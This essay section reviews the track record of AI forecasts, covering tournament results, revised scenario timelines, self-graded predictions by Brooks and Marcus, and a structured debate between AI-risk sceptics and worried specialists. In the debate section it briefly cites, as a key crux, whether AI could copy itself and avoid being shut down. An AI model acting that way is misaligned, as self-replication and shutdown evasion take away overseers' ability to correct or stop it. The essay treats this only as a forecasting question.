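The paper's explanation of why experts should do badly is more persuasive. People become good judges when they soon find out whether they were right, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades. It is also much easier to estimate how long a large amount of familiar work will take than to predict when somebody will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for so long that they thought a proof was probably not close. Levent Alpöge published one 14 years later, and hardly anyone had forecast it.

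### Forecasts with known outcomes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The answers to 38 of the 172 questions are now known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

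| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is a contest for school students, and AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. A common way to score such a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happened counts as 1. Lower is better:

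Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

Specialists: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Both groups did far worse, though the specialists did better than the other group on all four questions. If the questions were independent, the results would favour the specialists by a factor of about 65. But all four depended on how quickly the same kind of model improved, so the true factor is probably closer to what each question gives by itself, which is between two and four.

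Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because specialists in climate technology had also expected fast progress and were wrong. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may therefore tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, and in AI they happened to be closer to the truth.

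Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended existing trends. The formula did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Still, the result supports extrapolating over a few years, as METR and Epoch AI do.

The institute's newer panel, LEAP, has also underestimated the speed of progress on some measures. In the spring of 2026 it forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the predicted improvement had happened within three weeks, with nearly eight months of the year left.

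Todd, a panelist, has collected more of these comparisons. He forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts, but the best score had reached 94% by September. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and AI reached 53% a year before the deadline. He concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months.

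This conclusion suits Todd, because many readers accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His figures mostly match the original sources. He writes that on METR's measurement AI had already reached the three hours most people expected, but the expert and superforecaster medians were a little higher. He also reports his own mistakes, including his forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

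The largest known error in the surveys is in mathematics. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. If OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, that median was about 28 years too late. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis already has a certificate, but Alpöge steered the work, so a strict judge might not credit the AI alone. A median of 2054 also leaves some probability for 2026, but it would be hard to defend that date now by arguing over the wording.

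### Confident forecasts that came too early

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) cites official counts of radiologists in the United States, which rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and a continuing shortage. The increase refutes Hinton's advice more clearly than his forecast about software, because hospitals could still need more radiologists even if a program read scans better than they did. Radiologists do other work, and the number of scans can grow.

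His mistakes also went in both directions, since only a year earlier he had expected general-purpose AI no sooner than 2070.

The Ledger is an anonymous website that uses two language models to check its verdicts. It has settled five forecasts so far and counts four as misses. These are Hinton's forecast, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one it counts as correct came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who had bet Paul Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025.

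Only one in five of the predictions on the site came true, but the site deliberately features the most attention-grabbing ones, and some misses were much closer than others. Amodei's prediction about code came true at his own company, by his account, though some months late. Musk's forecast was much further off, and nearly a year after its deadline, even Dwarkesh Patel still thought models were worse than people at almost everything.

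A hit rate also means little unless we know how difficult the forecasts were. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions, 33 as correct and 13 as partly correct. A forecaster could beat that record by predicting only near-certain events.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the fullest grading on the confident side. It compares the dates in the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, with the dates when things happened. It estimates that, overall, events in 2025 moved at about 0.65 times the scenario's pace, so what takes 13 months in the scenario takes 20 months in reality.

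Some of AI 2027's forecasts were too high and others too low. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading laboratory would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors now put the lead at no more than two months. One of them told Second Thoughts that AI's effect on research speed got a low mark mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of that effect in early 2025.

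The group graded its own forecasts but chose an unflattering method. Seven of its 15 numerical forecasts concerned computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. Counting all 15 equally would have given a median pace of 0.84, but the group averaged by category so that computing power would not dominate. It also disclosed an error in a graph it had published with the scenario. AI had moved at 0.66 of the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 of the pace a correct graph would have shown.

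By August 2026 the group put the overall pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the forecast pace. A forecast that was somewhat too fast can still be much more accurate than its rivals. According to Todd, the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

An earlier essay with a similar outlook has a less clearly successful record. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main predictions and finds three on track, four undecided and one clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade away.

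### Whether money explains the laboratories' dates

People who doubt AI laboratory leaders' forecasts often point out that the leaders profit from them. A company that seems close to human-level AI can more easily raise money and hire talented people. The forecasts that Amodei, Altman and Musk got wrong were too early, which fits this charge.

The size of the mistakes is weaker evidence that salesmanship was the main reason for the leaders' early dates. If it were, disinterested people should have been closer to the truth. Todd estimates that what the leaders said would happen in six months typically took six to 18. By contrast, superforecasters, who had no laboratory to promote, put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold at 2.3%, and most published researchers' forecasts about mathematics were decades too late. LEAP's early results also showed few differences between people who work in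 the AI industry and everyone else on the panel.

AI company leaders also have a legitimate advantage, because they can see models months before the public does. But outsiders can't see those models, which makes the leaders' claims hard to check. For example, outsiders mostly have to take a company's word for how much of its code AI writes.

A reader could extend the leaders' dates instead of ignoring them. In January 2025, for example, Amodei predicted human-level AI in one to three years. If Todd's rule is right and such predictions take up to three times as long as promised, the latest dates become 2028 to 2034. But Todd based his rule on short forecasts over 18 months, and nobody knows whether it holds for something as demanding as human-level AI.

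Cautious forecasters have interests too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are turning their essay into a book, according to their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Rodney Brooks, who is sceptical about humanoid robots, runs a company that makes a different kind of robot. These interests don't make them wrong, but they are a good reason to ask for forecasts with dates and clear criteria, which Brooks has provided for longer than almost anyone.

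### The guarded forecasters' record

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concluded that the predictions had held up "pretty well" and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

His predictions about cars support this. He wrote that driverless taxis would reach fifty of the hundred largest American cities no earlier than 2028, and that electric models would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Some readers in 2018 took offence at his pessimism. By 2025 Waymo, the leading taxi service, had reached five major cities and planned to double that number in 2026. Electric cars made up less than 8.5% of sales in 2025.

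Many of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than", which makes them easier to get right. If he says that something will not happen before 2028, he is correct even if it never happens, and only early arrival can prove him wrong. He has partly protected himself against that too. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) describes a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but not in the form people promised. His example is Waymo, whose cars get help from remote staff when they are stuck.

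Brooks has a point, since a taxi that needs human help is not fully driverless. But he also predicted that no driverless service would let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, and many of Waymo's passengers would probably say they have already used such a service. He is fairer about his fifty-city prediction, for which he agreed to count services with remote helpers and still expects to be right.

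On AI itself, he predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that its key paper already existed. He counts this prediction as a success because language models became famous in 2023 and grew out of a 2017 paper, but he admits he had no idea what the big thing would be. Language models are a form of deep learning, so a stricter judge might mark the prediction wrong. His record is strongest on robots and deployment, and it is little evidence of how well machines will reason.

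Gary Marcus also grades his own forecasts, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Some were clear-cut, such as that AGI would not arrive that year. Others depend more on judgement, like his verdict that GPT-5 was underwhelming.

Being right that AGI will not arrive this year is weak evidence of foresight. If the true chance were 10% a year, someone who said "not this year" five times would be right every time with a probability of

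0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If the chance were 1% a year, the figure would be 0.95, so five correct answers would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.6.

Marcus's predictions for 2026 were riskier, and they look worse. He wrote that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, and that few would still publicly maintain that AGI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. The combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion in July, and by November several well-known forecasters thought AI would probably outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. Todd adds that when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that progress in mathematics would be rapid, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus did predict that he would do worse in 2026 than in 2025, because he thought the field had become more open to new ideas.

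### Capability and the economy

Most forecasters expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did. Cautious forecasts of AI's effects have been more accurate, except those about revenue. According to Todd's summary, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Most panelists also expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

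Predictions that total output and employment would barely change have held up. They have not yet faced a difficult test, however. With world output at about $120 trillion, revenue of $100 billion is less than a tenth of one percent:

100 / 120,000 ≈ 0.0008

AI companies could multiply their revenue by ten and still earn less than 1% of the world's output. Their customers may gain more from AI than they pay for it, but even a gain of several times the price would be hard to see in national statistics. These results do not show which camp is right either, because many confident forecasters also expected little change so early. Todd himself had written that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

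Robots and driverless cars are a better test of cautious forecasts, because people made bold promises about them whose deadlines have passed. Brooks's forecasts about them have been much closer than those of the companies he was answering.

### Months of argument and little movement

The 2022 tournament also tested whether experts could persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants had incentives to share their best arguments and four months for discussion, but neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views.

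The organisers then ran a smaller, more intensive version about the danger of AI rather than its timing. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls in the spring of 2023. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. All the worried participants were specialists, mostly from circles that already took the danger seriously, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

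The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even the worried group's drop had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after GPT-4.

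Misunderstanding does not explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Participants therefore looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. The institute gives an example of a worried participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it does not, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. These average out to the original figure:

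0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A consistent forecaster who expects to be more worried next year should already be more worried today. One answer to a crux can therefore change a person's mind a great deal, but the gap between two people may still shrink very little on average. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

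The worried group and the sceptics both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of the disagreement to broader assumptions. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. One forecast about a benchmark can hardly settle that difference. Participants also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, so some may have been waiting for each other.

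This stubbornness also appears in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported some change in their beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

Events seem to change people's minds more than debate does, though not always in the same direction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 15% of returning LEAP panelists raised their forecast of AI's importance by more than one point on the ten-point scale, and 11% lowered it by more than one point. Patel and Rob Wiblin changed their minds in 2026 after seeing new results, and Kokotajlo's group revised its dates after a single measurement by METR. All of them follow AI closely and had said in advance what they expected, which made it harder to explain away a surprise.

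### What the two camps agreed on in 2025

In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended the same workshop. Participants spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, then brought in Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Narayanan. In November the six published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

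Both sides thought AI could outscore the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail at something as simple as booking a flight in 2029. They expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not independently discover new science. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best humans. If strong AGI arrived within ten years, both sides thought the world would not be normal at all.

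They disagreed about whether that would happen. Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2030 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a laboratory could not build it by improving models alone, because the systems would also have to learn from experience in the real world, which is slow. They expected people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

When experts agree about the near future, it is harder for results to settle their other disagreements. If both sides give an outcome a 70% chance and it happens, the result favours neither. High scores on most existing tests are therefore not evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who had expected them and warned that such scores would not make jobs easy to automate.

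The mathematical results of 2026 are more awkward for both sides. Their shared forecast for 2029 failed within a year if OpenAI's model solved open problems largely by itself and if mathematics counts as science. The forecast's wording leaves both conditions open to dispute.

By November 2026, the *AI 2027* forecasters expected AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027, a move away from their common ground with Narayanan and Kapoor. The two camps now have a near-term disagreement, which they could not find in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that if AI does begin to improve itself, they will think it more likely that their whole thesis is wrong.
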